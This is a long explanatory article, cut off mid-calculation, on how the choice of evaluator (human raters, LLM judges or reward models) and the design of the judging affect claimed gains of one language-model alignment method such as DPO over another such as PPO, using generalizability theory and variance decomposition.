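# How much a claimed gain of one alignment method over another depends on who judges it

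## What an alignment comparison measures, and who does the judging

An alignment method is a way of training or steering a language model towards the behaviour that people intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, treats a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Most prompts have no answer key for any of these qualities, so researchers comparing two methods collect responses from a model trained with each and have an evaluator score them. The evaluator may be a person, a second language model or a model trained to predict people's preferences. The published result is usually a gap between two scores, and its size depends on the evaluator as well as on the methods.

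In an early and much-cited comparison, *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared summaries of Reddit posts from two methods, DPO and PPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because they had noticed that, under the first, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

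### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the common methods. People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the InstructGPT work), and training adjusts the model to imitate those responses. The other methods usually start from a model already trained this way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two steps. First, people compare responses to the same prompt; Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine at a time. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score, called a reward, so that the difference between two rewards predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. Then an algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the standard version, adjusts the language model to produce responses that earn high rewards. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model,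 because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The ideal solution to the RLHF problem has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to show that the reward of a response y to a prompt x equals β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. When two responses answer the same prompt, the prompt term cancels out of the difference between their rewards. The preference data can then train the language model directly, through a loss that falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys several later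 variants, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, that change the loss, the kind of feedback or the role of the reference model.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model generates n responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. It is a strong baseline but takes a lot of compute. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, it kept improving until around 128 responses per prompt.

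A claim that method A beats method B is always an inference from particular trained models, whose performance also depends on their starting model, data, settings and random seed. In the summarisation experiment, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, which makes it a fair attempt at comparing the methods. Most public leaderboards compare finished models that come from different developers and differ in nearly everything. Leaderboard data can show a good deal about how evaluators behave, but much less about whether DPO is better than PPO.

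### The evaluators and the scores they give

Human raters are the usual standard, but they are a particular group of people and they disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and two contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. The researchers say their procedure aligns a model to the preferences of these contractors and to their own, since they wrote the instructions, rather than to human values in general.

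An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice credibility by finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But high agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate measure of the gap between two methods, which also depends on which method the disagreements favour. Suppose a judge disagrees with the human verdict on 20% of prompts. If those disagreements favour each method equally often, the win rate (the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers one method's response) is unchanged, but if they all favour one method, it moves by 20 points. In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with individual people on 70% of judgements, while people agreed with each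 other on 65%, yet its win rate for DPO was 11 points below theirs.

Reward models, the third class, are used in training and sometimes in evaluation. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for evaluators, describes the reward model as scoring each response independently, with the higher score counted as the preference.

Scores come in three forms: rubric scores, pairwise comparisons and rewards. On a rubric, the evaluator scores a single response, say from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted that rubric scoring may miss subtle differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes, whereas pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. A reward looks like a rubric score but has no natural zero, because only differences between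 rewards for the same prompt carry information about preference. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting all rewards so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

### Three benchmarks that recur

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 hand-written questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, maths and roleplay. The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Developers of automatic benchmarks often use the Arena's ranking as their reference for human preferences.

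AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with baseline responses from GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the model's response to the baseline. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. They then used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

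Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. The judge compares each response with a baseline model's twice, once in each order, and rates its preference on a five-point scale. The original paper gave GPT-4-0314 as an example of a baseline. According to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), version 2.0 uses o3-mini as the baseline on hard prompts and either Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 as the judge. Because the baseline and judge have changed, Arena-Hard scores from different years may not be comparable.

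Papers report small gains on such benchmarks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 60 published improvements in rubric scores and found a median of 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Among 53 published win-rate comparisons, the median claimed gain was about 7 percentage points. An evaluator with a slight bias toward one method can produce gaps of that size.

### What cancels in a comparison, and what does not

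Suppose three evaluators score the same responses from methods A and B on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers below are invented, and each is an average over many prompts.

| Evaluator | Method A | Method B | Gain (B − A) | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 | 5.20 |
| LLM judge | 7.0 | 7.9 | +0.9 | 7.45 |
| Reward model | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 5.90 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.37 | +0.37 | 6.18 |

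Three papers, each with one of these evaluators, would report a modest gain for B, a large gain and a small loss.

The variance of a set of numbers measures how widely they scatter. It is the sum of their squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the count. For the three gains this gives 0.30. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.55, which is a typical distance from the average gain of 0.37. The standard error estimates how far the average of a sample this size would typically fall from the average across all evaluators of this kind. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 0.55/√3, or 0.32. An average gain of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.32 doesn't establish that B is better across such evaluators, and the 0.32 is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only three of them.

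Papers normally report a different standard error, the one over prompts. If the humans scored 500 prompts and their gain varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√500, or about 0.09, so the gain of +0.4 is secure for those humans. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error but would not resolve the disagreement between the humans and the reward model. The same check applies to the DPO result. Rafailov and colleagues list 272 respondents for that comparison. If each gave one independent verdict, the standard error of the win rate is about 3 points, and the human figure of 58% is well above an even split. GPT-4's 47%, over a similar number of pairs, would be compatible with a tie, so it is safer to conclude that its verdicts showed no advantage for DPO than that they favored PPO.

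The evaluators' averages, in the last column of the table, lie further apart than their gains do. The LLM judge's average is 2.25 points above the humans', several times the average gain. This is a difference in severity, meaning how strict an evaluator is across everything it scores, and it does no harm to the comparison. To see why, write each score as a sum of four parts: the overall average, an effect of the method, an effect of the evaluator's severity, and whatever remains. For the LLM judge:

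- Method A: 7.00 = 6.18 − 0.18 + 1.27 − 0.27
- Method B: 7.90 = 6.18 + 0.18 + 1.27 + 0.27

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the overall average and the 1.27 points of leniency, which appear in both. This leaves the average difference between the methods, 0.37 before rounding, plus 0.53, the extra amount by which this judge favours B. For the reward model, the corresponding extra amount is −0.57, which is enough to turn B's gain into a loss.

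Statisticians call the method and severity terms main effects and the last term an interaction, which represents how the method's effect differs from one evaluator to the next. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Every reading is wrong, but the difference between two rooms' readings is correct. A thermometer that reads high only in humid rooms would give the wrong difference between a humid room and a dry one. A hard prompt that lowers both methods' scores equally is like the constant two-degree error, and its effect cancels out of the comparison, provided both methods answered it.

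The cancelling works only if the same evaluator scores both methods. A reader who takes A's 7.0 from a paper with an LLM judge and B's 5.4 from a paper with human raters will conclude that A wins by 1.6 points, when both evaluators put B ahead. The evaluators must also use the scale in the same way. One that spreads its scores twice as widely turns a gain of 0.4 into 0.8 without favouring either method, and the difference would be counted as interaction in the arithmetic above. A wider spread could explain some of the LLM judge's +0.9 but not the reward model's −0.2, since stretching a scale never changes a sign.

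Pairwise comparison removes the effect of a judge's severity, because the judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. It does not remove the interaction between judge and model, which is a judge's consistent lean towards one model's responses. Yorke held fixed the responses of two finished models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to the Arena-Hard prompts and varied only the judging. Three identical runs with GPT-4.1 as judge gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Rerunning the judge changed the winner, or changed a win to a tie or a tie to a win, on about a fifth of the prompts. The average barely moved because random changes largely cancel over 500 prompts; between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A consistent lean would not cancel in this way. In an earlier round, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered the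 score by 4 points, while using Gemini 2.5 Flash left it almost unchanged. Yorke ran each substitute only once, with somewhat different code and settings, so the 4-point drop is only tentative evidence of an interaction.

### Two bodies of theory

Psychologists and educational researchers faced both problems when they had to decide whether an essay mark reflected the pupil or the examiner, and they developed generalizability theory in response. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in the 1960s and set it out in full in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 book is the standard modern treatment. As Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the theory provides a way to estimate how much a score would have changed under different but equally acceptable conditions. Researchers call each condition that could have been different (the prompt, the evaluator, the run) a facet,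 and split the variance in the scores among the facets and their interactions, which separates severity from interaction. In the classroom, the object being measured was the pupil. In Anand's work it is the language model, and in a comparison of alignment methods it is the method.

Measurement invariance means that among subjects with the same true level of a quality, the distribution of scores is the same whichever group they belong to. Researchers now cite William Meredith's formal definition from 1993, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) restate for AI evaluation in *Position*. They call the condition necessary for valid comparisons between groups. Psychologists typically use it to check whether a test works the same way for, say, native and non-native speakers. In an alignment comparison, the groups can be the methods, if an evaluator gives A's responses higher marks than equally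 good ones from B. They can also be the evaluators, if humans and reward models respond to different things. The condition has stronger and weaker forms, which distinguish evaluators who are merely more severe from those who disagree more deeply. In the invented table, an analyst using generalizability theory would treat the spread from −0.2 to +0.9 as uncertainty about B's advantage across a stated set of evaluators. An analyst testing for invariance would first ask whether the three evaluators score the same quality, because if the reward model mostly rewards brevity, the average gain of +0.37 combines scores for two different qualities.

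## Stating the claim and designing the judging

Published comparisons usually test narrower conditions than their headline claims suggest. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compares PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on LLaMA-7B and concludes that DPO and KTO do best on factual accuracy, while PPO and DPO lead in safety. All four methods started from the same SFT checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights) and used the same mixture of instruction and safety data. A single judge, Llama 3.1 70B, made most of the assessments by deciding whether each response was at least as good as a reference response. Expert annotators checked a sample of 1,920 responses and agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts. The design is careful, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with another starting model, other data or another judge. Researchers make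 these choices before collecting any scores, and the choices affect how widely their conclusion applies.

### The object of measurement

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is the thing whose differences the scores are meant to measure. In an alignment comparison, this could be a trained model under one prompt configuration, the trained model under any reasonable configuration, or the method itself.

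Anand measured how much this choice matters for finished models. The study's 42 "systems" were 14 language models, each under three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems. The share was 46.7% on AlpacaEval 2, 26.1% on Arena-Hard and zero on a set of prompts Anand selected to tell systems apart.

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², measures reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the objects. With a single judge, it cannot exceed S/(S + D), however many prompts the researcher adds, where S is the variance between objects and D is the variance that arises because judges disagree about which objects are better. This limit is the single-evaluator ceiling. For the 42 systems on MT-Bench it was 0.600, so S was 1.5 times D. If the object is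 the model rather than the system, the 55.7% of S that comes from configurations no longer counts. S drops to 0.66 times D, and the ceiling to 0.66/1.66, or about 0.40. Anand's own estimate is 0.404.

A comparison of methods has the same structure, with training runs in place of prompt configurations. Runs are nested in methods, meaning each run belongs to only one method, so the first DPO run has no counterpart among the PPO runs. With only one run per method, an evaluator cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the methods or from variation between runs.

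Recent evidence suggests that random variation between training runs can make it hard to tell which method is better. Each run depends on a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, so no evaluator's taste affects the scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, three DPO runs averaged 49.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and three KTO runs averaged 51.2% with a standard deviation of 1.8. The standard error of that 2.1-point gap is about 1.1, too large to establish that KTO is better. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

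Other kinds of training show similar spreads. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed varied about twice as much as the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), aligning a model's style with three seeds raised a measure of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points, a spread larger than the smallest effect.

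Some results hold up well across seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found that GAPO, a new preference-optimization method, beat SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points with three seeds. It reported the seed used during development separately, which is good practice. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the average gain of 3.1 points is wide, from 1.4 to 4.7, but it excludes zero. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training pipelines with three seeds and found that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed. It measured the political leaning of the model's answers, so the finding may not apply to win rates.

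Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, can matter as much as the method. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO models over a grid of learning rates and values of β and had LLM judges score the responses. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, equivalent to winning 73.3% of comparisons, and the worst settings did worse than the SFT model. Each setting had only one training seed, so some of the spread may come from the choice of seed. Even so, a paper that tunes its own method and runs the rival at default settings could report a large gain from tuning alone.

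The evaluator already matters at this stage, because researchers use scores to choose the settings. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate on chat benchmarks, which LLM judges score, was one-fifth of the best rate on benchmarks with fixed answers. Two judges ranked nine settings almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but they disagreed at 0.6 billion, where the correlation was −0.27. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's responses may have been too similar to tell apart.

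A claim about a method should state how the researchers chose its settings. A fair procedure tunes each method with the same search budget and the same judge, on prompts that are not used in the final comparison. It is also safer to leave the tuning judge out of the final comparison, because tuning fits each method to that judge's preferences.

### The universe of evaluators

The universe of evaluators is the set of evaluators for which the claim should hold. Evaluators are a random facet if the ones used stand for a larger set, and a fixed facet if they are the only ones of interest. "Random" means only that the researcher would have accepted other evaluators from the set, since nobody selects them by lot in practice.

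Kishore shows the difference with simulated data, in which three language models rate 120 learners' written requests using four wordings of the same instructions. The variance between the requests is 1.089. The error variance, after averaging over wordings and models, is 0.079, of which 0.051 comes from the models' disagreements about which requests are better. If the models are treated as random, so that the result applies to similar models too, the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.079), or 0.93. If they are treated as fixed, so that the result applies only to these three, the 0.051 counts as signal instead of error and the same ratings give a coefficient of 0.98.

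Many benchmark users would object that a judge needs no universe because it is part of the benchmark's definition. On this view, an AlpacaEval 2 score is the win rate according to a particular GPT-4 Turbo judge, and another judge would make a different benchmark. This view has some merit, because a common judge lets researchers compare results across papers, and replacing it makes that harder. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which users can swap the judge on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the published leaderboards.

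A claim based on one judge covers that judge alone. "DPO beats PPO on AlpacaEval 2" means that one version of GPT-4 Turbo, with one prompt, prefers DPO's responses. A paper that goes on to call DPO better aligned needs evidence from other evaluators. Even the narrow claim may not last, because companies can update or retire closed models. Lushtaku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring and which several of these benchmarks use as a judge. A fixed judge is still the right choice for a team that tracks its own model from week to week, as long as the judge's version doesn't change.

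A researcher who wants to make the broader claim has to say which evaluators it covers. Anand's main panel consisted of six current models from two developers. Anand added three more judges as tests: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of one of the six that ran through a different provider. Leaving those three out raised the ceiling on AlpacaEval 2 from 0.71 to 0.83. The copy disagreed with its original only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models disagreed with each other, so running one model through several providers does not produce a panel of distinct judges.

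Evaluator class (human, LLM judge or reward model) can also be treated as fixed or random. A sensible default is to treat the classes as fixed, since there are only three and readers care about them for different reasons, and to treat the evaluators within each class as random. The paper can then report a gain for each class instead of one average.

The researcher should settle the claim and the judging design before seeing any scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated a developer who tries ten configurations on a benchmark with one judge and one prompt wording, then reports the best result. This inflated the score by an average of 0.26 points on a 1–5 scale, close to the median gain of 0.28 (on a 0–5 scale) that Anand found in published papers. Averaging over three judges cut the inflation by 30%, and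 averaging over both three judges and five prompt wordings cut it by 46%.

### Crossed, nested and incomplete layouts

The layout determines who judges what, and with it which sources of variance the analysis can separate.

| Layout | Who judges what | What the analysis can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Every evaluator judges both methods on every prompt | Severity, and how the gap varies by prompt and by evaluator | Random noise from the three-way interaction, unless there are repeats |
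| Evaluators nested in prompts | Each prompt has its own evaluators, who judge both methods | The gap, and how it varies by prompt | An evaluator's consistent lean towards one method from random noise |
| Evaluators nested in methods | Different evaluators judge A and B | Nothing that a fair comparison needs | The gap from the evaluators' severity |
| Incomplete | Each evaluator judges both methods on some of the prompts, with overlaps | The same as the crossed layout, less precisely | Real effects from those of missing judgments, if these are not missing at random |

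Nesting evaluators in prompts, so that each prompt has different raters, often suits human rating because few people can read 500 pairs of long responses. The average then covers many people, and their individual leanings largely cancel. But this design provides no estimate of how strong those leanings are, so it can't be used to predict how much the result would change with a panel of three. If evaluators are instead nested in methods, so that each method has different raters, differences in the raters' severity no longer cancel when the methods are compared.

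An incomplete layout is a good compromise when the gaps are planned or random. In Kishore's simulation, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance estimate by more than 0.001. Gaps that depend on the response are riskier. If a judge tends to fail on long responses and one method writes longer ones, the remaining judgments underrepresent that method's long responses and distort its results.

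A researcher can repeat a comparison by asking the judge again about the same response, having the trained model generate a new response, or training the method again. Asking the judge again captures only the judge's noise, while retraining captures the combined noise of training, generation and judging. A judge's noise depends partly on the benchmark. In *SGDPO* (2025), GPT's repeated assessments of identical content were fairly consistent on MT-Bench but noticeably more variable on AlpacaEval 2.

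One verdict per combination of system, prompt and judge is not enough to distinguish random noise from a judge's real reaction to a particular response, so Anand asked each judge three times. Repeated verdicts are needed for only a subset of the prompts because they add little precision to the final comparison. Setting the judge's temperature (the randomness of its sampling) to zero does not replace repetition. Messing points out that a judge at temperature zero gives its most probable answer each time, even when it was close to giving another.

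Adding a null comparison helps check the analysis for faults. For twelve systems, Anand generated two more sets of responses under identical settings, which gave pairs whose true difference was zero. The usual single-judge protocol declared a difference in 2.5% of these pairs, below the nominal 5%. A much higher rate would have suggested a fault.

In every layout, researchers should record the exact version of each judge and the date of use, and keep the raw outputs. They should hide the names of the methods and shuffle the responses separately for each human rater. Blinding can fail if the form of a response reveals which method produced it, for instance because only one method's model prints its reasoning before the answer. JudgeArena can remove such reasoning before the judge sees the response.

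### Pairs, rubrics and scales

Pairwise comparison appears to make judges agree much more about which system is better. Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, for a total of 4,608 judgments. After Anand removed incomplete entries, 11 systems and 19 prompts remained. The single-evaluator ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), compared with ceilings of 0.600 to 0.792 on the 0–5 rubric with nine judges. One plausible reason is that choosing between two responses removes differences in how judges use a rubric's scale.

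Anand concludes that low ceilings are a feature of rubric scoring, not of LLM judging in general. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two sets of figures. With the six current judges, three of the four rubric ceilings were between 0.83 and 0.93, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of judges. The systems in the pairwise experiment also differed widely, with win rates from 0.10 to 0.87. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which response came first, and one interval extended down to 0.824. Two methods that start from the same SFT model will usually be closer together than these systems were, which lowers the ceiling further. A high ceiling also shows only that the judges agree, possibly because they share a bias.

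The order of the responses also affects pairwise judgments. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. In a direct comparison, always showing method A first would therefore raise its win rate by about 4 points over the average of the two orders. Comparing both methods with the same baseline from the same position would not fully cancel this advantage, because it varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Randomizing the order removes the bias on average. Judging every pair in both orders requires twice as many judgments, but it removes the bias for each pair and lets the researcher measure it.

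A researcher also has to decide how to count ties and strong preferences. Janiak and colleagues counted a tie with the reference response as a success, so a method that always tied would score 100%, the same as one that always won. JudgeArena prompts the judge to score both responses from 0 to 10 in a single call, then converts the difference d into a win probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3d)), so a two-point lead counts as a 65% win. This keeps some information about how strong the preference was.

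If the benchmark calls for a rubric, the rubric's details make a large difference. Anand scored MT-Bench responses with a generic 0–5 rubric and again with the benchmark's native protocol, which has its own prompt template, a 1–10 scale, and GPT-4's reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and 8 judges that both experiments shared, the native protocol raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798, and the share of total variance that came from real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because Anand gives no intervals for these matched ceilings. On the full data, the generic rubric's ceiling was 0.600, with an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.72. The template, scale and reference answers also changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

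Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied only the grading scale in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges each score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Overall, the correlation between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570, followed by 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these differences are weak grounds for preferring one scale.

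Their measure also penalizes differences in severity, which cancel out when methods are compared. A more useful result for comparing methods is that an LLM judge can rate the same response differently when only the scale changes. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, a judge's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged about 0.96 on moral dilemmas but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. A comparison should therefore use the same scale throughout, and the paper should report which one.

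### Failures that leave no error message

Some faults produce plausible data. Anand sent requests to the judges through a gateway that stored earlier responses and returned them when it received the same request again. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies. The judges seemed perfectly consistent, and anyone who missed the fault would have reported them that way. Anand noticed it because the logs included an identifier for each response, and the identifiers repeated.

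A second fault removed judges from the panel. Some judges reason before giving a score, and Anand had set an output limit that left room only for the score. These judges used up the limit on reasoning and returned empty responses, which the software did not treat as errors. In the native MT-Bench experiment, one judge returned so many empty responses that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 prompts. If nobody had counted the valid scores, the paper's methods section would still have listed that judge.

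Training can fail in the same way. Li found that three DPO runs with different seeds had all scored exactly 51.18%. The software that orders the training data had ignored the seeds, so the same run had been repeated three times. Once this was corrected, the runs differed. Li's largest experiment, which compared plain DPO with 19 variants using five seeds each, showed signs of the same fault. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, so it is unclear what their reported spreads measure. No variant was significantly better than DPO, but this does not show that the variants are equivalent to it, because even the best variant's 4.1-point lead missed the threshold for significance.

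Researchers can easily catch all three faults by confirming that every response has its own identifier, counting the valid judgments for each combination of judge and method, and checking that models trained with different seeds have different weights.

### An example design

Suppose a team wants to support this claim: "Current LLM judges prefer DPO's responses to everyday requests over PPO's when both methods start from this SFT model, use this preference data, and have equal tuning budgets." The object of measurement is the method, and the universe of judges is current LLM judges. The team also wants to know whether humans and reward models share this preference.

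The team tunes both methods using a judge and prompts that are not used in the evaluation, then trains each method with three seeds. The six trained models and the SFT model each respond to 200 new prompts, and the SFT model's responses are the common baseline. Six LLM judges from at least three developers compare every trained model's response with the baseline, seeing the pair in both orders. On 50 of the prompts, the judges repeat each comparison twice more in each order. For the null comparison, one trained model generates a second set of responses, which the judges compare with the baseline in the same way.

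Twelve people judge a subset of 75 prompts. Four of them see each prompt, two in each order, and each judges all six trained models on it, for a total of 150 judgments per person. Three reward models each score every response from the six trained models and the SFT model once.

| Part of the design | Calculation | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, main comparison | 6 trained models × 200 prompts × 6 judges × 2 orders | 14,400 |
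| LLM judges, repeated verdicts | 6 trained models × 50 prompts × 6 judges × 2 orders × 2 repeats | 7,200 |
| LLM judges, null comparison | 1 trained model × 200 prompts × 6 judges × 2 orders | 2,400 |
| Human raters | 6 trained models × 75 prompts × 4 raters | 1,800 |
| Reward models | 7 models × 200 prompts × 3 reward models | 4,200 |
| Total | | 30,000 |

These numbers are only a starting point, since the best allocation depends on variances that a pilot study would estimate. Three runs per method give only a rough idea of how much training runs vary. Lushtaku and colleagues report prices from $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand judgments for the judges they tested, so the 24,000 LLM judgments would cost between $6 and $100. Training six models and paying twelve raters will cost far more.

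## Splitting the variance in the scores

After collecting the judgments, the researcher can split the variance in the scores among the methods, the prompts, the evaluators and their combinations. The calculation is a longer version of the four-part sum used on the invented scores in the first section.

### The model

Let X_mpjr be the score that evaluator j gives to method m's response to prompt p on repeat r. In a fully crossed design,

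X_mpjr = μ + ν_m + ν_p + ν_j + ν_mp + ν_mj + ν_pj + ν_mpj + e_mpjr

Here μ is the overall average, each ν is a deviation from it that averages zero, and e is the change from one repeat to the next. The variance of each term is called a variance component and is written σ² with the same subscript.

| Component | What it measures | In the gap between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_m | Real differences between methods | The signal |
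| σ²_p | Some prompts get higher scores than others | Cancels |
| σ²_j | Evaluators differ in severity | Cancels |
| σ²_pj | Evaluators are harsher on some prompts than on others | Cancels |
| σ²_mp | Methods do better on some prompts than on others | Error that more prompts reduce |
| σ²_mj | Evaluators favour different methods | Error that only more evaluators reduce |
| σ²_mpj | Evaluators react differently to particular responses | Error that more prompts or evaluators reduce |
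| σ²_e | An evaluator's verdict changes when asked again | Error that more of anything reduces |

If each combination has only one verdict, the last two components cannot be separated. If each method has several training runs, the model needs another component for runs within methods. Without it, σ²_m includes the variance between runs.

A study can estimate how much of the variance comes from a condition, such as the choice of judge, only if it varies that condition. With a single judge, the judge's biases count as real differences between methods, and no statistic can separate the two afterwards. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free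 answer key. The coefficient depended mostly on how much the answers differed, so it did not show how accurate the judge was.

### Estimating the components from a two-way table

Suppose J evaluators each score M methods, and let X_mj = μ + ν_m + ν_j + ν_mj be the average score evaluator j gives method m. Three mean squares are enough to estimate the variance components.

1. Average each row over the evaluators. Every row contains the same average severity, so severity does not make the rows differ. The expected variance of the row averages is σ²_m + σ²_mj/J. Multiplying their observed variance by J gives the mean square for methods, MS_m, whose expected value is Jσ²_m + σ²_mj.
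2. Do the same for the columns. Multiplying the variance of the column averages by M gives MS_j, whose expected value is Mσ²_j + σ²_mj.
3. In each cell, take the score, subtract the row average and the column average, and add back the overall average. Square these leftovers, add them up and divide by (M − 1)(J − 1). The result, MS_mj, has expected value σ²_mj.

Setting the observed mean squares equal to their expected values and solving gives the estimators:

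- σ²_mj = MS_mj
- σ²_m = (MS_m − MS_mj)/J
- σ²_j = (MS_j − MS_mj)/M

This is analysis of variance (ANOVA) used as a method of moments. The Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same estimators for a table of models by test questions. The second line includes a subtraction because evaluators' leanings push the row averages apart even when the methods are equally good.

### Five models and five judges

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions and the same five score the answers from 1 to 10. These are finished models from different developers, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence about training methods.

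| Model | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.752 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.718 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.614 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.864 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.130 |
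| Average | 7.956 | 8.790 | 7.554 | 8.990 | 7.788 | 8.216 |

The row averages have a variance of 0.500, so MS_m is five times that, or 2.501. The column averages have a variance of 0.404, which gives an MS_j of 2.022. For the leftovers, take Qwen's verdict on itself. Its row and column averages predict 7.130 + 7.956 − 8.216 = 6.87, and the actual score is 8.02, so the leftover is +1.15. The 25 squared leftovers add up to 5.209, and dividing by 16 gives an MS_mj of 0.326. Therefore:

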